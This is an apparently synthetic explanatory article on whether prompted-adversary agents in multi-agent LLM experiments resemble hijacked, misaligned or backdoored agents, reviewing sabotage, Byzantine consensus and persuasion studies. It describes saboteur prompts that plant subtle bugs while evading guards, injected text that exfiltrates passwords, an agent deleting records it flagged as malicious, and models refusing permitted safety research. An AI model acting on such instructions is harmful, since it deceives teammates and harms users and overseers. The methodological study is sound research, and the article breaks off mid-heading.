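# Do Language-Model Agents Told to Be Malicious Resemble Agents That Really Are? The External Validity of Prompted-Adversary Experiments

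## What is a prompted adversary, and what is it meant to stand for?

A prompted adversary is a language-model agent that researchers have instructed to act maliciously in an experiment, without changing the underlying model. To measure how well a team of cooperating agents copes with a bad member, researchers put a prompted adversary in the team, tell it to deceive or sabotage the others, and record how much worse the team does. They usually draw conclusions about real deployments, where the bad member will often have become malicious in some other way.

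### A team with a bad coder

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model, called its backbone model here, plus "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools, exchange messages and keep a memory. An agent's role comes mostly from its system prompt, which is text that the developer places before everything else the model reads and that the model treats as standing instructions. A multi-agent team is several agents that exchange messages to finish a task together. They may run on the same backbone model and differ only in their prompts and tools.

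In one common layout, an orchestrator splits up the work and hands the pieces to specialists. A small version might use three agents to write software. The manager receives a request, breaks it into parts and decides when the program is ready. The coder writes the program. The tester runs it and reports any problems.

A researcher turns the coder into a prompted adversary by adding a few sentences to its system prompt, instructing it to keep doing its job but plant subtle bugs that the tester is unlikely to notice. The tester and the manager remain honest agents, meaning that they try to do the assigned task, and nobody tells them about the change. Only the coder's prompt indicates that it is a saboteur, that it has teammates to fool, and that they might catch it.

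### The threats behind the experiment

At least four quite different things could put a bad coder into a real team.

An outsider could hijack the coder. For example, a web page it opens for documentation might contain hidden text telling it to add a line of code that sends passwords to a stranger's server. The malicious goal belongs to whoever wrote the page, while the coder's own system prompt still asks for good code. OWASP (2025), a software-security organisation, cites a real case, EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a channel for stealing data. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model.

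Hijacking also varies in extent and duration. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) separates full compromise of an agent from "goal hijacking", where instructions that look like part of the job quietly redirect it. The effect may end with the session, or last much longer if the injected text reaches the agent's persistent memory.

The coder could instead be misaligned, with unintended harmful tendencies that come from its training. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists this among the security risks of agents, noting that a model no attacker has touched may still game its specifications or pursue the wrong objectives. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) cites earlier findings that training a model on something as narrow as insecure code can make it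 misbehave on unrelated tasks. A misaligned coder has the same flaw in every session. If the tester and the manager run on the same backbone model, they have the flaw too, and an experiment that corrupts only one of the three agents does not reproduce that situation.

Someone could also have tampered with the model before the team used it. A backdoored model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or date. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that the trigger may fire only after thousands of sessions, or never during testing. A cruder attacker could swap the coder's backbone model for one that behaves badly all the time.

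Finally, the coder could belong to a hostile party. Reid and colleagues exclude this case by considering only teams in which one organisation configures every agent. Ye and Steinhardt call this case, in which the deployer instructs the agent to reach its goal at all costs, the most obvious way for a bad agent to arise.

| Bad coder | Who holds the malicious goal | How long it lasts | What the coder knows about the team |
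|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted adversary | The experimenter, through the system prompt | The whole run, if the coder keeps to its role | What the prompt tells it, often including whom to fool |
| Hijacked agent | An outside attacker | One step or one session; longer if it reaches memory | What an honest coder knows; the attacker may know nothing |
| Misaligned agent | The model itself, in its weights | Every session, and every copy of the model | What it picks up from its role and its messages |
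| Backdoored or swapped model | Whoever tampered with it | Until someone replaces the model; a backdoor lies dormant between triggers | Often no more than an honest coder, since the tampering can predate the team |
| Hostile party's agent | The deployer | As long as the deployer runs it | Whatever the deployer has found out and passed on |

The prompted coder closely matches the hostile party's agent, because a hostile deployer and an experimenter both write a malicious system prompt. But the deployer can also watch the team and rewrite the prompt, which makes the agent an adaptive adversary.

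The match with a hijacked coder is looser. Chu describes an order of authority that agents should respect, running from the developer down through the operator and the user to the environment, which includes web pages and tool outputs. A prompted coder is obeying instructions from the top of that ranking, as it should, while a hijacked coder has failed to ignore instructions from the bottom, which it should distrust. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the two to behave alike afterwards.

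### Internal, construct and external validity

Whether these mismatches matter depends on what the experimenter concludes. Methodologists have standard terms for this, which *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* takes from Cook and Campbell.

Internal validity concerns cause and effect within the experiment. Suppose the team writes worse programs after the researcher adds a sabotage instruction to the coder's prompt. The instruction may have caused the decline, or the longer prompt may merely have distracted the coder. A control prompt of the same length, with harmless content, would help to settle which. Ye and Steinhardt took a similar precaution with their fine-tuned agents. For each model they trained on bad data, they trained a twin on good data, so that extra training alone could not explain the difference.

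Construct validity concerns whether the thing in the experiment is what the researcher calls it. The coder in the example is a model following an instruction to plant bugs. Calling it a "malicious agent" is an inference, which could be wrong even if the experiment is otherwise flawless. External validity is the extent to which the result holds under other conditions, such as with another backbone model, on other tasks, or with a coder that does harm for a reason other than being told to.

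The difference between a prompted coder and a hijacked one can fall under either heading. A researcher who concludes that "this team resists malicious members" has a problem of construct validity, since the prompted coder may be a poor specimen of the class. One who concludes that "this team resists coders told to plant bugs" has made a sound but narrow claim, and anyone who applies it to hijacked coders takes on a problem of external validity. (Psychologists often use "construct validity" as the umbrella term for all of this, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains.)

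Researchers who test language models often don't check whether their tests measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity and only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

### The performance drop

Most of these experiments come down to one subtraction. Let P(S) be the average score of team S when every member is honest, and let P(S, a) be its average score when adversary a takes one of the seats. The performance drop is

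D(S, a) = P(S) − P(S, a).

Here a stands for everything about the adversary: its instructions, its backbone model and its position in the team. Each average covers a set of tasks and preferably repeated runs too, because language models give different answers on different runs. A team is resilient if its D is small. If the honest team solves 80% of its programming tasks and the team with the bad coder solves 62%, then D is 18 points.

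Which team seems more resilient can depend on whether the researcher reports the drop in points or as a percentage. If team A falls from 90 to 72 and team B from 60 to 45, team A loses more points (18 against 15), but team B loses a larger share of its score (25% against 20%). D can also be negative. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that deliberately injected errors sometimes improved a team's results, by as much as 12.1% for one team built around debate.

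A more serious limitation is that D measures only harm to the assigned task. The hijacked coder that leaks passwords may still deliver a program that passes every test, in which case D is zero even though the attack succeeded completely. For such threats, researchers need the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the adversary achieves its goal.

### Size, ranking and detectability

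An experiment with a prompted adversary p may support three separate claims about a real threat r.

The claim about size is that D(S, p) is close to D(S, r). If the prompted coder lowers the team's performance by 18 points, the real one will lower it by about the same amount. Someone deciding whether a team is safe enough to deploy needs this claim to be true.

The claim about ranking is weaker, namely that if team S loses less than team T under the prompted adversary, it will also lose less under the real threat. That is enough for an engineer choosing between two designs.

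The claim about detectability, which does not involve D, is that a method able to tell the prompted adversary from honest agents will do about as well at identifying the real adversary. The method might be a suspicious tester, a second model reading the messages, or a classifier applied to the model's internal activity.

The damage done by corrupted agents can change from one model to another while the ranking of team structures stays the same. Huang and colleagues compared three team structures under two methods of corruption, one that rewrites an agent's profile so that it makes stealthy errors and one that inserts errors directly into its messages. When they moved from GPT-3.5 to the stronger GPT-4o, the average performance drop from rewritten profiles grew from 11.42 to 18.22 points, while the drop from inserted errors went from 12.12 to 11.28. Inserted errors therefore did more damage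 with GPT-3.5, and rewritten profiles did more with GPT-4o. In all four conditions, however, hierarchical teams lost least and linear chains lost most. This is only mildly encouraging for rankings, because the study compared just three structures and neither method involves a hijacked or misaligned agent.

A prompted adversary can also resemble a real one in other respects but differ in how easily it is detected. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on single models, not teams. For detectors that use a model's internal activity or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 when models were prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 when the lying came from training (guessing would score 0.50).

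A failure of detectability can then upset the ranking. Take two designs. One relies on a tester that reads the coder's explanations and looks for signs of deceit. The other uses three coders and a majority vote. Suppose that a prompted saboteur gives itself away fairly often, and costs the first team 5 points and the second 10. A misaligned coder that sounds perfectly sincere might cost the first team 15 points and the second still 10. The size has carried over exactly for the voting team, and the order of the two designs has reversed. (If all three coders share the misaligned model, the vote is not much use either.)

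This also limits the usefulness of Reid and colleagues' suggestion to multiply a failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor where the simulation is less trustworthy. Applying the same factor to every design makes the estimated failure rates more cautious but doesn't change their order, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

### Why researchers prompt adversaries at all

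Prompting a model to be malicious is attractive because it takes almost no work, and it can be done on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot access. Ye and Steinhardt studied both prompted and fine-tuned bad agents. They wrote three versions of a prompt, ranging from a general order to win at all costs to an explicit order to abuse the system for reporting misconduct. They also fine-tuned models on 20,000 samples each.

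Prompting also lets the researcher run the same team on the same tasks with and without the sabotage instruction, and choose which agent to corrupt and what it should aim for. This control is imperfect. Huang and colleagues point out that no prompt can guarantee, say, syntax errors in 20% of a program's lines, which is why they built their error-inserting method. Tighter control can also make an experiment too contrived to generalise, a problem that *Quantitative Research Designs, Hierarchy of Evidence and Validity* describes in clinical studies.

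Prompted-adversary experiments are also repeatable. Another laboratory can rerun one with the same prompt, and although individual runs will differ, the averages should be comparable as long as the backbone model is still available. A real incident, by contrast, happens once, to one system, and often leaves incomplete records.

The remaining reason is that real examples are scarce. Cooney and colleagues say that researchers lack examples of highly capable misaligned models, which may be the case they care about most, and so have to estimate how results from artificial cases will generalise. One alternative is to build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, but it is also a stand-in.

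The shortage of real examples is a much weaker reason to use prompted adversaries in studies of hijacking. The public contest that NIST describes produced working attacks against all 13 models, so a researcher who wants to know how a team copes with a hijacked coding agent can hijack one. A prompted adversary is already close to an agent that a hostile party controls. Researchers most need a substitute for misaligned agents, but they have very little to check that substitute against.

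## How do the standard experiments corrupt an agent, and what do they report?

The study by Huang and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is a good example of these experiments. Huang and colleagues gave teams ordinary work, such as programming and translation, and tested which team structures cope best when one member does the work badly. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to make teams produce toxic text or spread misinformation.

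### Corrupting the agent or its messages

They named their profile-rewriting method AutoTransform and their error-inserting method AutoInject.

AutoTransform is a prompt for turning an honest agent's profile, the text that defines its role, into a malicious one. A language model first identifies the agent's task from its profile, then lists ways of getting that task wrong that the other agents would find hard to notice. Finally, it rewrites the profile to include those errors while keeping the agent's normal duties. The prompt includes a warning that guards will check everything the agent writes but will never look at its profile. A coder's new profile might still contain instructions to write working Python functions, but also a suggestion to start a loop at 1 instead of 0.

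AutoInject intercepts the agent's messages on their way to the team and selects each one for corruption with probability Pm. A language model then replaces a share Pe of the lines or sentences in each selected message with wrong ones. By default Pm is 1.0 and Pe is 0.2, so every message has errors in about a fifth of its lines. The experimenter can choose between syntactic errors, such as a missing colon, and semantic errors, which leave the code valid but make it give the wrong result.

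An agent under AutoInject isn't really a prompted adversary, because nobody has told it to do harm. It is more like a careless colleague, and will try to fix a bug if a teammate points it out. Huang and colleagues study clumsy agents as well as malicious ones, so both methods suit their purpose, but only AutoTransform is directly relevant to malice.

### Six teams with one bad worker each

Huang and colleagues used six existing multi-agent systems, two for each of three team structures. In a linear team, messages travel in one direction. In a flat team, agents exchange messages as equals. A hierarchical team combines both patterns and usually includes an agent that assesses the others' work.

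| Structure | System | Agents | Corrupted agent | Agent that delivers the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | User |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic |

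The tasks were 164 Python problems, 50 arithmetic problems with hidden traps, 100 Chinese sentences to translate into English, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming. Each team ran once on GPT-3.5 and once on GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5 wrote all the malicious profiles and all the injected errors. The honest agents did not know that one teammate was faulty.

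In these main experiments, the corrupted agent never delivered the final result. Both hierarchical teams had an honest judge or critic between the bad worker and the final answer, so their good scores are evidence that they can withstand a bad worker under an honest boss, but little evidence of how they would do under a bad one. In a side experiment on MetaGPT and Camel, Huang and colleagues did corrupt the agents that assign the work (the product manager and the user), and this hurt both teams more than corrupting the agents that carry it out.

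### How much the teams lost

Averaged over both models and both methods of corruption, hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points out of 100, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. These are the separate drops behind the averages:

| Condition | Hierarchical | Flat | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 6.43 | 10.44 | 17.38 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 4.88 | 14.12 | 17.35 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 6.96 | 10.60 | 37.10 |
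| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 3.78 | 7.01 | 23.04 |
| Average | 5.51 | 10.54 | 23.72 |

The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2%. These are percentages of the honest team's score, and they cover only GPT-3.5. The honest hierarchical teams scored 53.00, so a loss of 6.43 points under AutoTransform is 12.1% and a loss of 4.88 under AutoInject is 9.2%. The abstract uses only the AutoInject figures, which are 9.2% for hierarchical teams, 26.0% for flat and 31.2% for linear. So anyone who cites the 9.2% as resilience to malicious agents is citing the older model under the method that involves no malicious agent. (An earlier version of the paper, which used only GPT-3.5, put the hierarchical losses at 23.6% and 22.6%.)

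The ranking is the same in every row, but the three structures did not face the same mix of tasks. Errors hurt programming most, and the linear and flat groups each include a system that was tested only on programming. All six systems have programming scores for GPT-3.5 under AutoInject, so comparing only those scores is fairer. The hierarchical teams still lost least, an average of 15.9 points, but the linear and flat teams switched places, with the linear teams losing 29.3 and the flat teams 31.7.

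The hierarchical advantage also comes mostly from one system, MAD, which lost 8.5 points on those programming problems. AgentVerse lost 23.2, the same as MetaGPT, a linear team that started from a lower score. MAD has two debaters answering the same question, and only one was faulty, so the judge also saw an honest answer. MetaGPT has a single code engineer. Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchical result partly to the leader seeing several versions of the answer. If that is the reason, the spare worker protects the team, and a hierarchy without one might do no better than a linear team. They also acknowledge that they ran each system with its own prompts, so they cannot cleanly separate the effects of structure and prompt-writing.

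### Saboteurs that forgot to sabotage

With GPT-3.5, some of the agents that AutoTransform had corrupted did not stay corrupted. According to Huang and colleagues, as conversations grew longer these agents gradually lost track of the order to make errors and obeyed their teammates' requests to correct the code. Some also failed to produce errors in the first place, because the errors had to be subtle. A team can therefore look resilient when its adversary has simply stopped being one. (A model that refuses the role outright has the same effect on the score.)

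Huang and colleagues argue that AutoTransform's average damage rose from 11.42 to 18.22 points because GPT-4o follows the malicious profile more faithfully than GPT-3.5. The results by team structure fit this explanation badly. If teammates had been talking the GPT-3.5 saboteur out of its role, a more obedient saboteur should add the most damage in teams where teammates can reply to it. Yet the loss grew by only 0.16 points in flat teams and 0.53 in hierarchical ones. Nearly all of the increase came from linear teams, where the loss more than doubled. One possible reason is that the honest agents also moved to GPT-4o. They may have become better at catching errors as the saboteur became better at planting them, but a linear team gives them little chance to catch errors.

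The increase may not be real. When Huang and colleagues break the scores down by task, AutoTransform lowered them by an average of 6.0 points with GPT-3.5 and 6.1 with GPT-4o. The two breakdowns weight the six systems differently, because two of them did only programming, but weighting alone seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. It seems unsafe to conclude from this study that stronger models make more damaging saboteurs.

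### Errors that helped, and errors that were easy to catch

Huang and colleagues list ten combinations of task, team and model in which AutoInject raised a team's score, and one in which AutoTransform did. Nine of the eleven involve translation or the comparison of chatbot answers, where small errors matter less. Some of the gains may be noise, since one extra correct answer adds two points on the arithmetic test.

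But they offer two plausible mechanisms. In one Camel conversation, AutoInject added a bug just below an existing one. The other agent noticed the new bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both. In MAD, where all the agents share a backbone model, debates can get stuck repeating the same points, and a glaring error may break the repetition. Both mechanisms depend on an agent noticing the error, and a competent saboteur would avoid errors that are easy to notice.

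How the errors are distributed matters too. With GPT-3.5 on programming, honest teams averaged 64.7. When 8% of the faulty agent's lines were wrong, teams scored about the same whether the errors were packed into a fifth of its messages (53.1) or spread over two fifths (52.9). At 12%, teams scored 53.8 when the errors were packed into a fifth of the messages and 47.5 when they were spread over three fifths. Packed errors may do less damage because a message full of mistakes tends to prompt a request for corrections.

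The type of error can matter far more than this. Self-collaboration, which runs its code through an external compiler, scored 76.2 with honest members, 75.6 with syntactic errors in every message from the coder, and 40.9 with semantic errors. How vulnerable the team appears therefore depends on which errors the experimenter chose. Huang and colleagues also found that a comment claiming a bug had been fixed could get wrong code past the other agents.

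They tested two defences on Self-collaboration and Camel. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's profile to check incoming messages for deliberate errors before starting its own work. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and rewrites any that look faulty. Together they recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. In the earlier version of the paper, which tested each defence separately against AutoInject, both helped, but neither restored the original score and neither was clearly better. The Challenger's text also states as fact that the team contains a vicious agent. That was true in the experiment, but a deployed team would have to work under the same warning even when every member is honest.

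### An adversary that stops the team from agreeing

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, measured the harm such a warning can do. They based their adversary on the Byzantine agent from distributed computing, which may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different members. Their version could propose any number and give any reason for it, but it had to send everyone the same message and could not block messages or impersonate other agents.

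The agents play a game in which each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group must settle on one number, with no reward for any particular choice. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a public justification, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. If they vote to stop when all honest agents hold the same number, and one of them started with it, the group has reached valid consensus. If they vote to stop in any other state, the consensus is invalid. If the rounds run out, there is no consensus.

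Even without an adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs with 4, 8 or 16 agents ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in only 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Qwen3-14B's success rate was also lower when the prompt mentioned that Byzantine agents might be present, although none were: 59.1%, against 75.4% without the warning.

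Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, all running on Qwen3-14B, and ran each configuration 25 times. They report that valid consensus collapsed quickly and that most failures were timeouts. They give the rates for each number of adversaries only in a chart, where two bars are at zero because every run timed out. With 25 runs, a zero is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. Invalid consensus, in which the group stops on a bad result, remained rare throughout.

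That finding is real for this game, but the instructions and rules both make it more likely. The Byzantine agent's prompt tells it to keep the honest agents from agreeing, and counts a timeout as a win. It gives no reward for steering them towards a chosen number, so the study cannot show that they would resist an adversary that tried to. The prompt also recommends voting to continue as usually the best move. With three Byzantine agents there are eleven voters, and stopping the game takes two thirds of the votes, rounded up to eight. If the adversaries all vote to continue, the game stops only if all eight honest agents vote to stop. The same is true with four adversaries. The rules also count a timeout as failure even if the honest agents all hold the same number by then.

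Huang and colleagues corrupted an existing member, so the team stayed the same size, but Berdoz and colleagues added adversaries, which increased the group from eight agents to as many as twelve. Larger groups did worse in their game even when every agent was honest, so a group of twelve honest agents would be a useful comparison for the group with four Byzantine ones.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), a follow-up that dropped the vote, suggests that the voting rule is not the whole explanation. Its game runs for a fixed number of rounds and succeeds if all the honest agents end on the same number. The experiments used 15 honest agents running on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, in batches of ten runs. Without adversaries, 60% to 90% of the runs in a batch succeeded. With two Byzantine agents, the success rate ranged from 0% to 80% across batches, and with six it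 was 0% in every batch, however many rounds the agents had. Classical theory guarantees that some method of reaching agreement exists when N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the total number of agents and B is the number of Byzantine ones. With 15 honest agents and six Byzantine ones, N is 21 and the threshold is 19, so agreement was possible, but the honest agents failed to reach it.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removes the B highest and B lowest proposals before an honest agent sees the rest. Success rose to about 100%. But they had ordered each Byzantine agent to push towards the top or bottom of the range, where the filter cuts, and had not told it about the filter. As they point out, an adversary that kept its proposals inside the honest range could get past it. The filter also raised success from 60% to 100% in groups with no adversary, so it was partly fixing the honest agents' own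 difficulty in agreeing.

Huang and colleagues and Berdoz and colleagues therefore tested adversaries with quite different jobs:

| | Huang and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who is corrupted | One existing worker, never the agent that delivers the result | One to four extra agents, added to eight honest ones |
| By what instruction | AutoTransform: do your job but make subtle errors. AutoInject: no instruction, wrong lines inserted into messages | Prevent agreement while appearing cooperative |
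| Backbone models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B |
| What the adversary can do | Hand in bad work | Propose any number, argue for it, and vote against stopping |
| What is measured | Points lost on four kinds of task | Share of runs ending in valid, invalid or no consensus |

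## What happens when the model playing the adversary refuses or drops its role?

Some of Huang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 saboteurs lost track of their instructions partway through. Other models may never take on the role, because developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and an instruction to deceive one's teammates can look like one. A model may refuse outright, soften the role (for instance, by planting a bug so crude that any tester would catch it), or reveal its prompt to the tester. In all these cases, the team looks resilient although it faced little or no attack.

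### Two very different teams with the same score

Let c be the compliance rate, s the attack success rate in the trials where the model plays its part, and b the rate at which the team fails with nobody attacking it. A share c of the trials contain a working adversary, and these fail at rate s. The remaining 1 − c contain no attack and fail at rate b. An experimenter who counts failures over all trials therefore sees

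observed success = c·s + (1 − c)·b.

Suppose two hypothetical teams each fail 5% of the time without sabotage. Against team A, the model complies in 50% of trials and succeeds in 80% of those, so the observed attack success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425. Against team B, it complies in 95% of trials and succeeds in 45% of those, which gives 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.43. The teams look about equally resilient, with A slightly ahead, but a saboteur that always carried out the attack would succeed almost twice as often against A as against B.

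Compliance can differ between teams in the same experiment because the adversary often runs on the same backbone model as its teammates. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) set up their teams this way in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. They told one agent to keep to its normal role while manipulating the others into a harmful action, and the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. They also found that more capable models did more harm. But the saboteur changed along with its targets, as it did when Huang and colleagues moved to GPT-4o, and it may simply have been more willing to comply.

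If nobody measures how often the adversary complies (c), the observed success rate is weak evidence of how often it succeeds when it does comply (s). For example, if the observed rate is 0.425 and the success rate without compliance (b) is 0.05, s could be anywhere from 0.425 to 1. It would be 0.425 if the adversary always complied, and 1 if it complied in about 39% of trials and succeeded in all of those.

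In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three honest GPT-4o agents had to gather at one point on a line within ten rounds, while a fourth had secret instructions to stop them. The honest agents succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 95% when the fourth agent was also honest. In two of the ten personality mixes tested, they did better with the saboteur than without it. The table of results doesn't show how often the saboteur followed its instructions. On those numbers alone, it could have tried in every run and mostly failed, or tried in a tenth of the runs and always succeeded.

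The first seems likelier. Sun and colleagues also trained an attacker that inserts its chosen position into a fixed message, so it cannot refuse. That attacker brought the success rate down only to 83%, and with 500 runs of each attack, a three-point gap could easily be chance.

The formula also assumes that a refusing agent affects the team exactly as an honest one would, which is doubtful. A coder that refuses to take part may submit no code, and the team then fails because it has no coder. A coder that confesses makes its teammates wary. Measuring the failure rate in the refused trials directly is safer than using the honest team's rate, b.

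Softening raises a different problem, because it makes compliance a matter of degree. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gave single models 49 hazardous tasks and sorted the responses into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The GPT model refused 24% of the tasks, partly complied with 53% and fully complied with 22%. Its compliance rate is therefore 22% or 76%, depending on whether partial compliance counts.

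### Attackers that would not attack

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) checked whether their attackers had attacked. They gave one model five turns to press another to write an essay denying an established fact. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B each served as both attacker and target on six topics, with ten conversations per combination. On some topics the target almost never wrote the essay, which looked like strong resistance.

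But sometimes the attacker had never asked for an essay. Nogueira and colleagues call the share of opening messages that contain the request "attacker complicity". It was 100% for Grok, 97% for Opus and 73% for Qwen. On Holocaust denial, Qwen made the request in none of the 29 openings they classified, so its results on that topic are no measure of the other models' resistance. (Oddly, the only Holocaust-denial essay in the main experiment came from a conversation with Qwen as the attacker. It may have come from the one opening they did not classify, or from a request after the first message, which the measure ignores.)

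The models more willing to make the request were not more skilled at getting what they asked for. Grok always made the request but obtained the essay in only 12% of its conversations, compared with 34% for Qwen and 41% for Opus. The Opus figure may be too low, because a length limit cut off some of its messages mid-sentence. Such a fault lowers s and could easily be mistaken for a half-hearted attack.

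### Why not just drop the refusals?

In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the adversary's refusals cluster on the most harmful topics, where the targets also resist hardest. Throwing out the trials in which the adversary refused is therefore not a sound remedy, because it works only if refusals are random.

Their published counts show that excluding conversations in which the attacker didn't make the request can change which attacker ranks higher. Over all 180 conversations per attacker, Opus leads Qwen by 41% to 34%. With those conversations excluded, Qwen leads by about 46% to 42%, assuming they contained no essays apart from the occasional one on Holocaust denial. Qwen moves ahead because the exclusion removes all its conversations on the hardest topic and more than half of those on another hard one. If the five topics on which both models made the request count equally, Opus leads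 again, by 49% to 46%.

Dropping trials in which the model refuses is a bigger problem when the refusal comes mid-conversation. An attacker that refuses in its opening message can't be reacting to its target, which hasn't replied yet, but a saboteur that gives up after the tester has questioned it three times may have done so because of the tester. If so, dropping the trial removes a success the team earned.

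Retrying until the model cooperates also distorts the sample. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants would sabotage AI safety research. They found no sabotage, but two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the work. The model running the test could rewind the conversation after a refusal and try another approach. If a model refuses twice and cooperates on the third attempt, its refusal rate is 0% if only the last attempt counts, 100% if any refusal counts, and 67% if all three attempts are averaged. Souly and colleagues therefore keep these measures separate. Researchers can also select whole models. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) admits an adversary only once it reliably gives wrong answers.

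It is better to keep every trial and report the figures that make up the overall result. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts refused runs as failures in one of its main scores and reports the refusal rate beside it. *AgentHarm* (2024) reports an overall harm score, a refusal rate and a harm score for responses that weren't refusals. If a sabotage experiment reported figures like these, plus the honest team's failure rate, readers could work out which kind of team it had tested.

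Refusal counts can be wrong. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), all 91 refusals logged for Claude were actually error messages from an overloaded server. An agent can also stay harmless without refusing, because it is confused, fails to carry out the action or silently ignores the request. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), an automated judge found an explicit refusal in only 58 of 100 conversations in which an agent had safely handled an attack.

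### The simulated user that never answered

An extreme case comes from outside sabotage research. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conversation with simulated users, which are language models playing a person. In one environment, PersuadeGym, the agent argues against an opinion the simulated user holds and earns a reward if that opinion shifts.

When Claude Opus 5 played the user, it refused on all 672 turns and returned no text. Phan and colleagues replayed five of the requests separately, and it refused all five again. Their example concerns whether to make expensive anti-ageing therapies available, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the identical input, so the subject matter does not explain the refusals. After each refusal, the environment inserted a stock reply about having trouble understanding the argument, left the opinion unchanged and gave a reward of zero.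 Every agent therefore scored 0.00, however well it argued. Phan and colleagues treat these scores as failures of the simulator.

This is only an analogue of an adversary experiment, since the simulated user was just a conversation partner. But it shows that when c is zero, the score no longer depends on what is being tested. Here the refusals made every agent look hopeless, whereas in a sabotage experiment they would make every team look safe. A compliance rate of 50% is harder to notice than a row of identical zeros, because it produces believable scores.

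Models that accept a difficult role can still play it too gently. Phan and colleagues also ran one GPT-5.5 agent on a set of customer-service tasks. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% of those in which leading commercial models played the customer.

### Many models don't refuse

Refusal is far from universal. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) attacked four-agent teams running on ten models, all now old. They used a scale from *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, to sort the outcomes into immediate refusal, delayed refusal, failure without refusal, and success. Three of their attacks alter agents' system prompts. A Byzantine agent gives wrong or useless output, colluding agents cooperate on something harmful, and contradicting agents derail the work with conflicting answers.

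In teams built with the AutoGen software, 78 of the 90 reported combinations of model, team layout and one of these three attacks had no refusals, and the highest refusal rate was 8%. One agent in the study flagged an order to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, and then deleted them. Refusals may have been rare partly because the models were working as agents. *AgentHarm* found that GPT-4o and Claude models refused more often when the same kind of harmful task came as a plain chat request.

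A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee a high compliance rate, though. "Failure without refusal" can include a saboteur that was stopped by its teammates, one that botched the job, and one that did nothing. Between 66% and 100% of the collusion trials ended this way. Collusion counted as a success only if both conspirators acted. With GPT-4o agents taking turns in a fixed order, both acted in 6% of trials, but at least one did in 48%. These are roughly the rates we would see if each conspirator acted 28% of the time, independently of the other.

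Refusals also varied with the team around the model, which complicates comparisons between team structures. When the attacker added a malicious instruction to the user's request, Gemini-2.0-Flash-lite refused immediately in 2% of trials under a central orchestrator, but in 50% and 54% in the two layouts without one. Llama-3.1-8B had some of the lowest safety scores in two of the AutoGen layouts but the highest in teams built with CrewAI, another framework. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute its high scores in CrewAI largely to refusals.

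They also tried an agent that relied on persuasion alone. It failed with every model and every layout, and they suggest that current agents may be fairly robust to persuasion. But the attack success rate could also be zero because the persuaders were unwilling or inept.

### When a refusal should count

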